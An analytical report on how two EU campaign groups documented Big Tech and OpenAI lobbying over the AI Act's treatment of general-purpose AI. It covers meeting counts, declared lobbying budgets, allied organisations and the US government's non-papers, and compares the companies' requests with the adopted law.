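# How Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl documented Big Tech lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021-2023

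## How the AI Act was negotiated and who tracked the lobbying

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on its content in December 2023. In between, companies, trade associations, non-profit groups and the United States government lobbied the people writing it. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, documented the lobbying by Big Tech, meaning Google, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook), Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI, the much smaller company behind ChatGPT, became a prominent lobbyist only in 2023.

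Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl focused mostly on the dispute over general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many purposes, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Other companies often build these systems into their own products, and the Act's original design had no obvious place for them. For more than two years, the EU institutions argued over whether responsibility for the risks should fall on the company that builds the general system or the company that puts it to a particular use.

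### The two groups

Both groups are openly campaigners rather than neutral observers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which dates its work to 1997, calls itself a research and campaign group that exposes and challenges the "privileged access and influence" of corporations in EU policy-making. LobbyControl, a non-profit association founded in 2005, reports on lobbying in Germany and the EU and campaigns for stricter rules on it. In August 2021, before most of the lobbying on the AI Act had taken place, *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), a study for both groups, called the technology industry's concentration of economic and lobbying power "poison to our democracy" and asked for legal instruments to break up the largest digital companies. This view bears on which documents the groups looked for and how they read them, though it does not make the documents they later published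 any less genuine.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both refuse corporate money. Corporate Europe Observatory also refuses EU money and relies on individual donors and foundations. It received €980,178 in grants in 2023, according to its *Who we are* page. Its funders for 2024 included the Adessium Foundation, the Open Society Initiative for Europe and Reset, an organisation that wants to stop Big Tech companies "from profiting off public harm". LobbyControl relies more on support from the public. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2022/23* (2023), lists 7,710 supporting members and spending of €1.71 million for 2022. Under LobbyControl's rules, no single donor may supply more than a tenth of its annual budget. The Schöpflin Stiftung, a German foundation, has given grants to both groups. This funding gives neither group a commercial stake in AI rules, though some of their funders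 share their aims.

### What the Act regulates

The Commission built the Act around risk. The duties depend mainly on how someone uses an AI system, and they grow with the harm that use could do. The proposal had four levels of risk, which the Council of the EU still uses to explain the law.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data | Ban |
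| High | Software that helps an employer choose between job applicants | Strict requirements and a conformity assessment before sale |
| Limited | A chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

A conformity assessment checks that an AI system meets the law's requirements, for instance on data quality and human oversight. People lobbied over, among other things, whether companies could assess their own products. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an estimate that only 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems would face an assessment.

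The Act also divides duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank uses it to hire staff, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. (Earlier drafts said "user" where the final law says "deployer".)

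General-purpose AI adds a third company to this chain. Suppose the software firm built its ranking program on a language model from Google. Google didn't intend the model specifically for hiring, and the firm can't see how Google trained it. Lobbyists and campaigners often called every company after the model's developer a "deployer", including firms like this one. Under the Act, the firm is a provider, and much of the argument over "providers" and "deployers" was about how to split the work of compliance between the model's provider and the providers that build on it.

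### From proposal to agreement

EU laws like the AI Act pass through three institutions. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each draw up their own version. Finally, all three negotiate a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. Lobbyists have different people to persuade at each stage, and the public sees more of some stages than of others.

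The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, after three years of preparation that included an expert group and a public White Paper. The proposal did not cover general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". During the drafting, the people worth lobbying were the officials of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and the commissioners in charge, among them Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, who presented the Act. Outsiders could read the finished proposal and consult the list of lobby meetings that the Commission has kept online since December 2014. The list then covered commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments. LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*, a note on the groups' own lobbying database, puts their number at about 400, out of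 a staff of more than 30,000.

In the Council, the government that holds the six-month presidency drafts the compromises, and national officials work through them in a closed working party. Slovenia held the presidency in the second half of 2021 and received written comments from eighteen member states on the first 29 articles. Its progress report of 22 November, a Council of the EU note (2021) to the member states' ambassadors, announced a new part of the law on general-purpose AI (GPAI). The draft followed a week later. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key passage, under which putting such a system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Whoever then gave the system a specific purpose and sold it for that purpose would count as the provider. General-purpose AI thus entered the text through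 an exemption that the Commission's proposal had left implicit.

At this stage lobbyists could try to influence ministries in 27 capitals and the diplomats who represent those governments in Brussels. The diplomats did not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. The progress report was marked "LIMITE", which restricts circulation, and outsiders following the drafts relied heavily on copies that reached the trade press.

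France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its text of 13 May, which Open Future describes in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), deleted the exemption and brought general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" under the Act. Their providers would have to meet some of the high-risk duties and help companies that built on their systems to comply. They would also do their own conformity assessments, which the draft called internal control. National officials discussed the plan in the working party on 17 May. According to the minutes, which Schyns later obtained, some governments welcomed the change and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation".

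Meanwhile, in December 2021, the Parliament settled on Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as rapporteurs, the MEPs who lead on a bill. The other political groups named shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill for them. MEPs had tabled thousands of amendments by the deadline in June 2022. The amendments were public, so anyone could see which MEPs wanted which wording. It was harder to find out who had talked to those MEPs beforehand, because only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings with lobbyists. MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not.

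The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), explained that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had specified how in a later "implementing act" based on a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council's decision to put off the hard question of how to apply them can hardly have been a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. Europe.Table's *AI Act* (2022), a trade-press report of 15 November, shows that the Czech presidency had sent out its final compromise the previous Friday.

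The Parliament, which had not yet voted, responded in March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and shadow rapporteur, objected that this would cover activities "that are not risky at all". The MEPs agreed on a layered scheme, which the two lead committees approved in May by 84 votes to 7. It introduced the term "foundation model", which researchers at Stanford University had coined for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Foundation models would not be high-risk by default, but a new Article 28b would require their providers to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material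 used in training. The full Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL reported in *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

The first trilogue took place the same day. More followed on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October, according to a Council of the EU note (2024). The last began on 6 December and ended in a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The negotiators worked from a document that showed the Commission, Parliament and Council texts side by side, with the draft compromise in a fourth column. On general-purpose AI, they had to reconcile the Council's postponement with the Parliament's Article 28b.

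Lobbyists now had reason to approach all three institutions at once, including the governments that did not take part in the talks but instructed the Council presidency, which negotiated on their behalf. The public could compare the opening positions, and the Parliament's negotiators reported back to their committees after each round. But the institutions did not publish the compromise text in the fourth column as it changed, so outsiders relied on leaks to learn what was under discussion in a given week. The Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force that August.

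### Where the groups got their evidence

The groups took their figures on lobbying money and staff from the Transparency Register, the EU database in which lobbying organisations declare their budgets, lobbyists and interests. They accessed it through LobbyFacts, a website they have run together since 2014, which copies the register daily and keeps entries back to 2012 that the official site no longer shows. For the 2021 study, Bank and colleagues began with 1,277 companies that had declared an interest in the digital economy. They removed those whose business was not digital and added members of the big technology trade associations. Companies declare spending in brackets, and the researchers used the bottom figure of each bracket except the lowest, so their totals tend to be low. However, companies fill in the entries themselves, with very few checks. The declared sums also cover all of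 an organisation's EU lobbying, so they don't show how much it spent on the AI Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory also studied published lobby meetings, using the Commission's list and data on MEPs' declared meetings from Parltrack, an independent project that collects information on the Parliament's work. Schyns's January 2023 download from Parltrack contained 35,287 meetings, and *Byte by byte*, the group's November 2023 report, drew on 51,846. The researchers counted a meeting as about AI if its title or related-file field mentioned AI in any language, and they sorted the lobbyists into industry, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies. This method misses meetings about the Act that MEPs logged under other labels, for example "digital policy", and includes meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act. Reporting was voluntary for most MEPs, and some of those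 required to report did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them.

Meeting logs rarely record what anyone said, so Corporate Europe Observatory filed freedom-of-information requests. The Commission released minutes, emails and company papers. Sweden released Council documents and, in 2023, position papers that companies had sent to member states during the trilogues. The group published those position papers in full, and they are the strongest part of the record because readers can check the companies' own words. They are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but do not show whether the recipients agreed. Individual MEPs do not have to answer such requests about their meetings, so this method also leaves gaps in the record of lobbying in the Parliament.

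For the February 2023 report, Schyns also interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts, several of whom stayed anonymous. Their accounts help explain how lobbying works day to day, but readers cannot check them. Google and Meta did not respond to her interview requests, and Microsoft said it was unable to accommodate hers, so she drew their side mostly from their papers and public statements.

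The main publications from these years are the following:

- August 2021: *The Lobby Network*, by Max Bank, Felix Duffy, Verena Leyendecker and Margarida Silva, for both groups. It deals with the digital industry's lobbying in general, and mainly with two other laws, on online platforms and digital markets.
- February 2023: *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, by Camille Schyns, for Corporate Europe Observatory alone.
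- 2022–2023: a petition by both groups for open trilogues, alongside which LobbyControl reported a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies.
- June 2023: a report by *TIME* magazine on OpenAI's lobbying, independent of both groups.
- 2023: an update of the spending study, by both groups.
- November 2023: *Byte by Byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory alone, published while the trilogues were still under way.

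## The campaign groups' case: meetings, spending and allied organisations

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that technology companies had far better access to EU lawmakers than their critics did, and that the companies used money and well-placed allies to secure it. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion article published during the trilogues, Corporate Europe Observatory researcher Vranken wrote that the companies called for rules on AI in public but in private "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models".

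### Who met whom about AI

By 16 January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 different lobbyists, according to Schyns. Companies had 391 of the meetings and trade associations 174, together 565, or 56 per cent of the total. Academics, think tanks and civil society groups had 257. Another 154 were with public bodies, and Schyns could not classify the remaining 36. Excluding the public bodies and unclassified meetings, the business share rises to 69 per cent. Civil society groups alone had 13 per cent of all the meetings, less than a quarter of the number business had.

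Schyns's keyword search also included every entry that mentioned AIDA, a temporary committee that looked at AI policy in general. Her figures go back to 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, so some of these meetings can't have been about the bill. She counts think tanks that take money from Google as think tanks rather than as business, which makes the business share look smaller than the groups would say it is.

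Google had the most meetings with MEPs, at 28. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft (14), Siemens (12), the digital rights network EDRi (11) and Meta (10). Bosch, Huawei, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, had nine each. MEPs were therefore willing to see BEUC, a well-organised critic, more often than they saw Microsoft. Civil society representatives told Schyns that they found the Parliament more receptive than the Council.

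BEUC, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch accounted for about 30 per cent of all civil society meetings. Few other civil society groups had the staff to meet MEPs repeatedly. Google, Microsoft and Meta together accounted for only 9 per cent of the business meetings, because hundreds of other companies and associations also met MEPs. The 56 per cent figure therefore covers business as a whole. It is evidence that MEPs heard from business much more than from its critics, but not that they heard mostly from Big Tech.

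MEPs also choose whom they meet. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61 per cent of the industry meetings and 23 per cent of the civil society meetings. The Greens and the Left held 13 per cent of the industry meetings and nearly half of the civil society meetings. The imbalance therefore partly reflects which parties hold more seats and what their members want to hear, as well as how hard each side lobbied.

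The gap widened in 2023. Between January and 12 October, MEPs logged 277 meetings on AI, and 185 of them, or 67 per cent, were with business, as Corporate Europe Observatory found with the same keyword method. Civil society's share fell to about one in ten. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, when the rapporteurs proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. OpenAI had four meetings that month and seven over the whole period. (Meta had needed about four years to reach ten.)

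The Commission's meetings were more skewed towards business. Its senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with business, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. Lobbying of the Commission peaked in June and July, just after the Parliament adopted its position, although the Commission's official role in the trilogues is to mediate.

Business had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI, or 87 per cent, compared with 202 of the 271 meetings, or 75 per cent, that Bank and colleagues had counted on the two laws for online platforms and digital markets. Civil society had 12 per cent of the senior meetings on AI in 2023. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a joint study with Corporate Europe Observatory, cites a count by the publisher Table.Media in which NGOs had 22 per cent of meetings on all subjects with commissioners' personal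 staff during the Commission's 2019–2024 term. The two counts don't cover exactly the same officials, but the difference is large enough to suggest that access on AI was more unequal than usual, even for Brussels. I find this comparison more persuasive than the raw percentages, because there is no obvious fair share to measure them against.

A count of meetings misses other ways that officials take civil society's views into account. Two members of the commissioners' staffs, Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, told Bank's team that they had made an extra effort to do this on the platform laws, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations.

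### What the companies spent

Bank and colleagues put the digital industry's lobbying at €97 million a year in 2021, with 612 companies and associations active. The ten largest spenders declared €32.75 million, against €17.75 million for the top ten in chemicals and €12 million for the top ten in finance. The €97 million does not include spending by all 612 organisations. The researchers counted 69 companies from other sectors, such as Bayer and Bosch, but left their budgets out of the total. Another 84 companies had no entry in the Transparency Register, and 18 had entries without a figure. The total therefore covers between about 440 and 510 organisations.

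Two years later, the total had reached €113 million and the number of organisations 651, according to the groups' September 2023 update, presented in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*. Most of the growth came from the largest companies. The next update, in October 2025, put the total at €151 million, 56 per cent more than in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). TechCentral.ie (2025) gives the number of organisations as 733, a rise of only 20 per cent over the same period, so spending grew much faster than the number of organisations. The groups also estimated that the industry had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit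 record high* (2025) reports that the industry lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025.

The joint study of June 2026 puts technology's lobby spending at €73 million. This doesn't mean that spending halved, because LobbyControl and its partner counted only organisations that declared at least €1 million, 23 of them in technology. Their budgets had grown by 58 per cent since 2020. Finance came close behind on this count, with €66.75 million, so the size of technology's lead depends a good deal on which organisations are counted.

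In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published its own analysis of registers and meeting records. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish account of the analysis, lists 302 meetings with the Parliament and Commission for Google since the June 2024 election, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. No single European company had as many. The newspaper found errors and gaps in the records and called its figures estimates. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) also cites a count by the trade publication Emerce, in which OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are among the seven American companies with the most Commission meetings since 2025.

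The declared annual budgets of the four companies that feature most in the groups' reports changed as follows:

| Company | 2021 (€ million) | 2023 (€ million) | 2026 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.75 | 5.5 | 5.5–6 |
| Microsoft | 5.25 | 5 | 7 |
| Meta | 5.5 | 8 | 10 or more |
| Apple | 3.5 | 7 | 8 |

The 2023 figures for Google and Microsoft come from The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023). LobbyControl's *Lobby expenses and number of lobbyists top 20 companies*, a table of declarations from 2021 to 2023, lists a different figure for Microsoft, €7 million, probably because the company updated its entry in between. The table above uses Andersen's range for Google in 2026, while Kitson gives €4.5 million.

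The groups count the bottom of each declared range, so a firm that declares €100,000 to €199,999 adds €100,000 to the total, though it may have spent nearly twice that. This makes the totals conservative as long as the declarations are honest. But companies also over-report. In 2025 the groups complained about suspect entries, and the register's staff investigated. LobbyControl reports that the resulting corrections added €2.45 million to declared budgets and removed €45.3 million. The groups now remove implausibly large entries before adding up the figures, a check that Bank's team did not describe in 2021.

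A larger difficulty is that the sums cover more than the AI Act. In 2021 the industry lobbied mostly on the platform and digital markets laws. Apple doubled its budget by 2023 but was not among the ten most frequent visitors to MEPs on AI. The dates also weaken Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the rise to €113 million "coincided" with the Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI. Companies declare past spending, and Apple's €7 million, for example, was for 2022. The rapporteurs made their proposal in March 2023, so it can't explain Apple's increase.

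The totals also provide no information about OpenAI. Neither the September 2023 update nor *Byte by Byte*, which counts the company's meetings, gives a budget for it. It is unclear whether OpenAI had declared one by September 2023.

The money does buy a permanent presence. A parliamentary assistant told Schyns that Microsoft has a team in Brussels, an office a hundred metres from the Parliament and regular meetings, so it already knows people when a bill like the AI Act arrives. This is a plausible account of how budgets lead to access, but the link is loose, since Google had more AI meetings than anyone else while its declared budget hardly changed.

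### Allies and intermediaries

Companies also reached lawmakers through organisations that represented a wider group. In September 2022 BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU institutions to "reject the recent proposals on General Purpose AI". Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech companies had asked some of the small firms in his network to sign. His organisation advised them not to. He argued that if the developers of general systems had no duties, the small firms that built on those systems would have to do the costly compliance work.

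BSA replied that most uses of general-purpose AI are low-risk, and that the proposals would burden developers "large and small" and deprive users of useful tools. BSA is openly a software industry association, so its letter was not covert. It is harder to say whom the small-business signatories represented.

Allied for Startups is a network of start-up associations whose sponsors include all five Big Tech companies. It told Schyns that it forms its positions with its member associations, and it has said that sponsors have no vote. It also pointed out that the proposed duties would apply to many European start-ups. Both sides have a point, because start-ups' interests differ. A firm that builds a hiring tool on Google's model gains if Google has to share the work of compliance, while a firm that trains its own general model gains from an exemption. The sponsorship is a good reason to ask which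 of these firms the network was speaking for, but it doesn't prove that Big Tech dictated its position.

Three MEPs had already complained to the Parliament's president that Big Tech-funded groups claiming to represent small firms were lobbying in "covert misleading ways". The complaint was about the platform law, not the AI Act, and had led to no public follow-up by February 2023. Axel Voss, the Christian Democrat shadow rapporteur, defended one such group, SME Connect, as a forum that takes no positions and "merely facilitates discussions".

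In September 2022 the United States government also sent the Czech presidency of the Council a non-paper, an unofficial document that diplomats use to float ideas. The Americans objected to the Act's broad definition of AI and its unclear criteria for high-risk uses. They also wrote that risk-management duties for all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". They sent a second paper in August 2023, this time with suggested edits. One edit would have required the outside experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites a Politico report.

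Schyns believes the industry influenced the first paper. She notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had people on a US government commission on AI, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and that a leaked Google strategy had included enlisting American officials to lobby the EU. The paper does overlap with the companies' demands, but the US government had its own reasons to protect an American industry and preferred voluntary rules at home. The reason given in the paper was a concern over whether the Act would "support or restrict cooperation". None of the published documents shows a company asking for the paper.

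The Commission's 2018 expert group on AI helped set the terms of the debate. Nearly half of its 52 members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Schyns counted nine academic and civil society members with funding ties to Big Tech. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe, and the think tank where he worked later led the study behind the Commission's impact assessment. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher, joined a short-lived Google advisory council while in the group. Both men have said they saw no conflict of interest. The Commission did not consider the ties serious enough to exclude anyone and did not answer Schyns's request for comment.

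Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said that its members deleted his "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed, and he called the result "ethics-washing". His account is good evidence of how the group's ethics guidelines lost their prohibitions, but weaker evidence about the law, because the Commission's 2021 proposal did ban some uses, including social scoring.

### What the counts leave out

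Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that when lobbying her, OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and members of Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments. No such account exists for most of the other meetings. Each recorded meeting also counts the same, whether it was a courtesy call or a talk between Google's chief executive and the president of the Commission.

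Many contacts go unrecorded, including those with national diplomats and MEPs' assistants. According to Commission minutes from October 2021, Facebook said it was in touch with member states about the Act, and one assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants than MEPs. Large companies can probably make more use of these routes than small NGOs, so the true imbalance may be greater than the recorded one, but nobody has measured it.

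The business column also mixes organisations that wanted different things. Toffaletti's alliance opposed BSA's letter, but its meetings would still count towards the 56 per cent because it is a trade association. Siemens and Bosch, both in the top ten, buy AI models as well as build AI products. But 150 European companies signed an open letter in 2023 against heavy rules for foundation models, so European industry often sided with Big Tech. Only the companies' own papers can show what each of them asked for.

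Even frequent meetings with EU officials may achieve little. Andersen reports that the environmental group WWF has had 431 meetings with the Parliament and Commission since June 2024, compared with Google's 302, but green groups have still struggled to stop the EU from loosening its climate rules.

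## The companies' case on general-purpose AI, and what the law ended up saying

Google and Microsoft argued that an AI model's level of risk depends on how it is used. A language model that suggests recipes can do little harm, but the same model could do a lot if an employer let it reject job applicants. On this view, the law should place duties on the company that chooses the sensitive use, because that company knows whom the system will affect and can decide not to go ahead.

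In a paper of 11 July 2022, which Schyns obtained, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". That autumn, Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council in an open letter that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer who did not know a tool's purpose had "no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements.

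The argument has some merit. A company can't show that its training data suit the people a system will judge until it knows who those people are, and it can't plan human oversight of a decision that nobody has described. The Commission had reasoned similarly in its 2020 White Paper, which *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) quotes as tying high risk to "both the sector and the intended use". The companies also had support outside the industry. *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a statement by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, calls requirements on the creators of general systems "unnecessary" because the Act already covered anyone who built a high-risk product on those systems. It adds that creators who wanted such customers already had reason to help them comply.

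Schyns answered that few small companies will ever train their own models, so exempting the developers would leave "a massive hole in the regulation". Small firms would have to vouch for models they cannot inspect, and any bias from the training data would pass into the products built on them. Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, shared the DIGITAL SME Alliance's concern about the burden on small firms, though it thought the burden was unintended.

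### A hiring tool as an example

In the earlier example, a software firm uses Google's language model to build a program that ranks job applicants, then sells it to a bank. If the program ranks women lower for technical posts, the firm may have given the model poor instructions, or the bank may have let the ranking alone decide who gets an interview, and Google can't see or fix either mistake.

But the model may also have learned in training to associate technical work with men. The firm can detect this, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. It can then try to correct the results or switch to another model. It can't examine the text Google used for training, and a small customer has little leverage to make Google retrain the model.

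Under Google's approach, the firm would be responsible for all of this. Under the French presidency's 2022 draft, Google would also have had to assess its model and help the firm comply. The Greens and the Left in the Parliament proposed amendments that would have made any system with undetermined uses high-risk. Google would then have faced the full set of duties even if nobody used its model for hiring.

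The companies' objection is strong against the Greens' and the Left's amendments, but much weaker against a duty to document a model, test it for common biases and pass the results on. A developer can do that without knowing how each customer plans to use the model. DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract, but a small firm would probably have to accept whatever contract Google offered.

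### What OpenAI asked for

On 20 June 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation (Perrigo, 2023). The story was based on documents the Commission had released under freedom-of-information rules. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An anonymous Commission source told *TIME* that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

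OpenAI did so in September 2022, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The paper is more mixed than the *TIME* headline suggests. The French draft exempted developers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks". It proposed to exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses, regularly assessed how people might misuse the system, and took "reasonable mitigation measures". The objection is sound, but the proposed wording named nobody to check whether the measures were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, who read the paper for *TIME*, summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate".

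OpenAI's account of its own practice also undercuts Microsoft's claim that a developer can't comply without knowing how its model will be used. OpenAI wrote that it would not support a customer who used GPT-3, its language model at the time, to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to draft job postings. It could enforce this because it controlled the interface customers used, so it could review who signed up and act on repeated abuse. A developer with that control knows a fair amount about what its customers are doing. That is far from enough to meet every high-risk requirement, but it made some duties feasible.

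The paper made three more requests:

- OpenAI wanted to drop an amendment in the Parliament's draft report of April 2022. The amendment would have made systems high-risk if they produced text that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.
- It wanted to update a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment, unless the change was likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights.
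- It wanted narrower high-risk categories for employment and education, so that help with writing job descriptions or exam questions would not count.

OpenAI accepted that a system should be high-risk if employers relied on it "as a primary input" for hiring decisions. But its suggested wording covered the screening of applications only for systems "intended to make" decisions about a person's suitability. The firm with the ranking program could have argued that its product merely advised the bank's staff, who made the decisions.

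Perrigo found that the amendment on human-seeming text was missing from the "final text" and that lawmakers had added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Leufer said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of EDRi said of the dropped amendment, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that it had given its views "at the request of policymakers". That fairly answers any suggestion of secrecy, but it doesn't change what OpenAI asked for in the paper.

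*TIME* was wrong to call the text final. It was the Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, and the trilogues were only beginning.

The timing also makes OpenAI's success harder to establish. *TIME* says the white paper went to the Commission and the Council, but the Parliament dropped the amendment. The rapporteurs' proposal of March 2023 still included the idea behind the amendment. Europe.Table reported on 26 April that they had deleted an entry of this kind from the draft. OpenAI's meetings with MEPs in March could explain the change, but so could Axel Voss's open opposition. The exemption for assistive systems also had other backers. *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), an industry letter, asked for something very similar that November and credited the idea to the Czech presidency.

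### Requests and results

The Council's decision of December 2022 delayed obligations for Google and Microsoft but did not exempt them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech presidency had proposed that high-risk general-purpose AI should meet all the high-risk obligations, which was not what Microsoft had asked it for. But the Council's text had a large gap. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* points out that developers could avoid responsibility with a "boilerplate legal disclaimer" that ruled out high-risk uses.

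The Parliament's Article 28b was a compromise between parties that disagreed openly. Schyns shows that the liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the conservative ECR group wanted to exempt general-purpose systems altogether. Article 28b gave foundation-model developers more duties than either group had proposed, but not the high-risk label that the Greens and the Left wanted.

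Corporate Europe Observatory published papers in which Google, Microsoft and Meta asked governments in autumn 2023 to trim Article 28b. The table compares the companies' main requests, and Google and Microsoft's 2022 position, with the Parliament's text and the adopted Act. The last column follows Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, except for the entries on evaluation and energy, which come from Article 55 and Annex XI of the Act.

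| Request | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No duties for the model itself (Google and Microsoft, 2022) | Duties for all foundation models | Duties for general-purpose models, with more for those that pose "systemic risk" |
| No reference to independent experts (Microsoft) | Independent experts help to check models | Developers must evaluate systemic-risk models but may do it themselves |
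| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google and Microsoft) | Public summary of copyrighted material | Summary of training content, and a duty to respect EU copyright law |
| "Energy efficiency" in place of "environmental impact" (Microsoft) | Reporting of environmental impact | Documentation of energy consumption |
| No top tier for advanced models (Google) | No such tier | A tier for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train |

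The companies lost on copyright and on the main question of whether developers should have duties at all. They did better on outside experts and the environment. The threshold of 10²⁵ is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and a lower one would have covered more models. Chun and colleagues describe it as a reported middle ground between the 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ that the Parliament and the Commission had wanted.

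Big Tech companies disagreed about the top tier. Google asked negotiators to reject it, and DOT Europe objected to labelling models "highly capable" or "high impact". By October 2023, Microsoft wanted the law to cover only the most capable models. The research group RCG had asked for a special category of "frontier models" defined by computing power, and for an AI Office to oversee them. The Act contains both, although RCG wanted the office to be independent and it is part of the Commission. A match between a request and the law does not prove that the request influenced the law. The loss of the independent experts is stronger evidence of the companies' influence, because Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove that specific safeguard, although the US government was pressing in the same direction.

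Schyns had predicted in February 2023 that strict obligations for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to come out of the negotiations. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), together with LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales, wrote that such AI was "largely exempted" and subject only to "a few transparency obligations". This is roughly right for models below the threshold but wrong for those above it, whose developers must register them with the Commission and meet a long list of safety and security requirements. The models above the threshold tend to come from the companies the groups were worried about. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, would have fallen into the top tier under discussion in October 2023.

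The groups had a better point about fundamental rights. Article 28b would have required every foundation-model developer to deal with foreseeable risks to those rights, but the adopted Act requires this only of developers in the top tier.

### Other explanations for the outcome

The Act has rules for models largely because of ChatGPT. Chun and colleagues write that its release caught policymakers off guard and led to significant changes. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* argues that the 2021 proposal was out of date from the start because the White Paper behind it was shaped by academic debates about an earlier type of automated system. The companies' preferred rule was therefore close to the original proposal. Events pushed the law away from that rule, though lobbying may have limited how far it moved.

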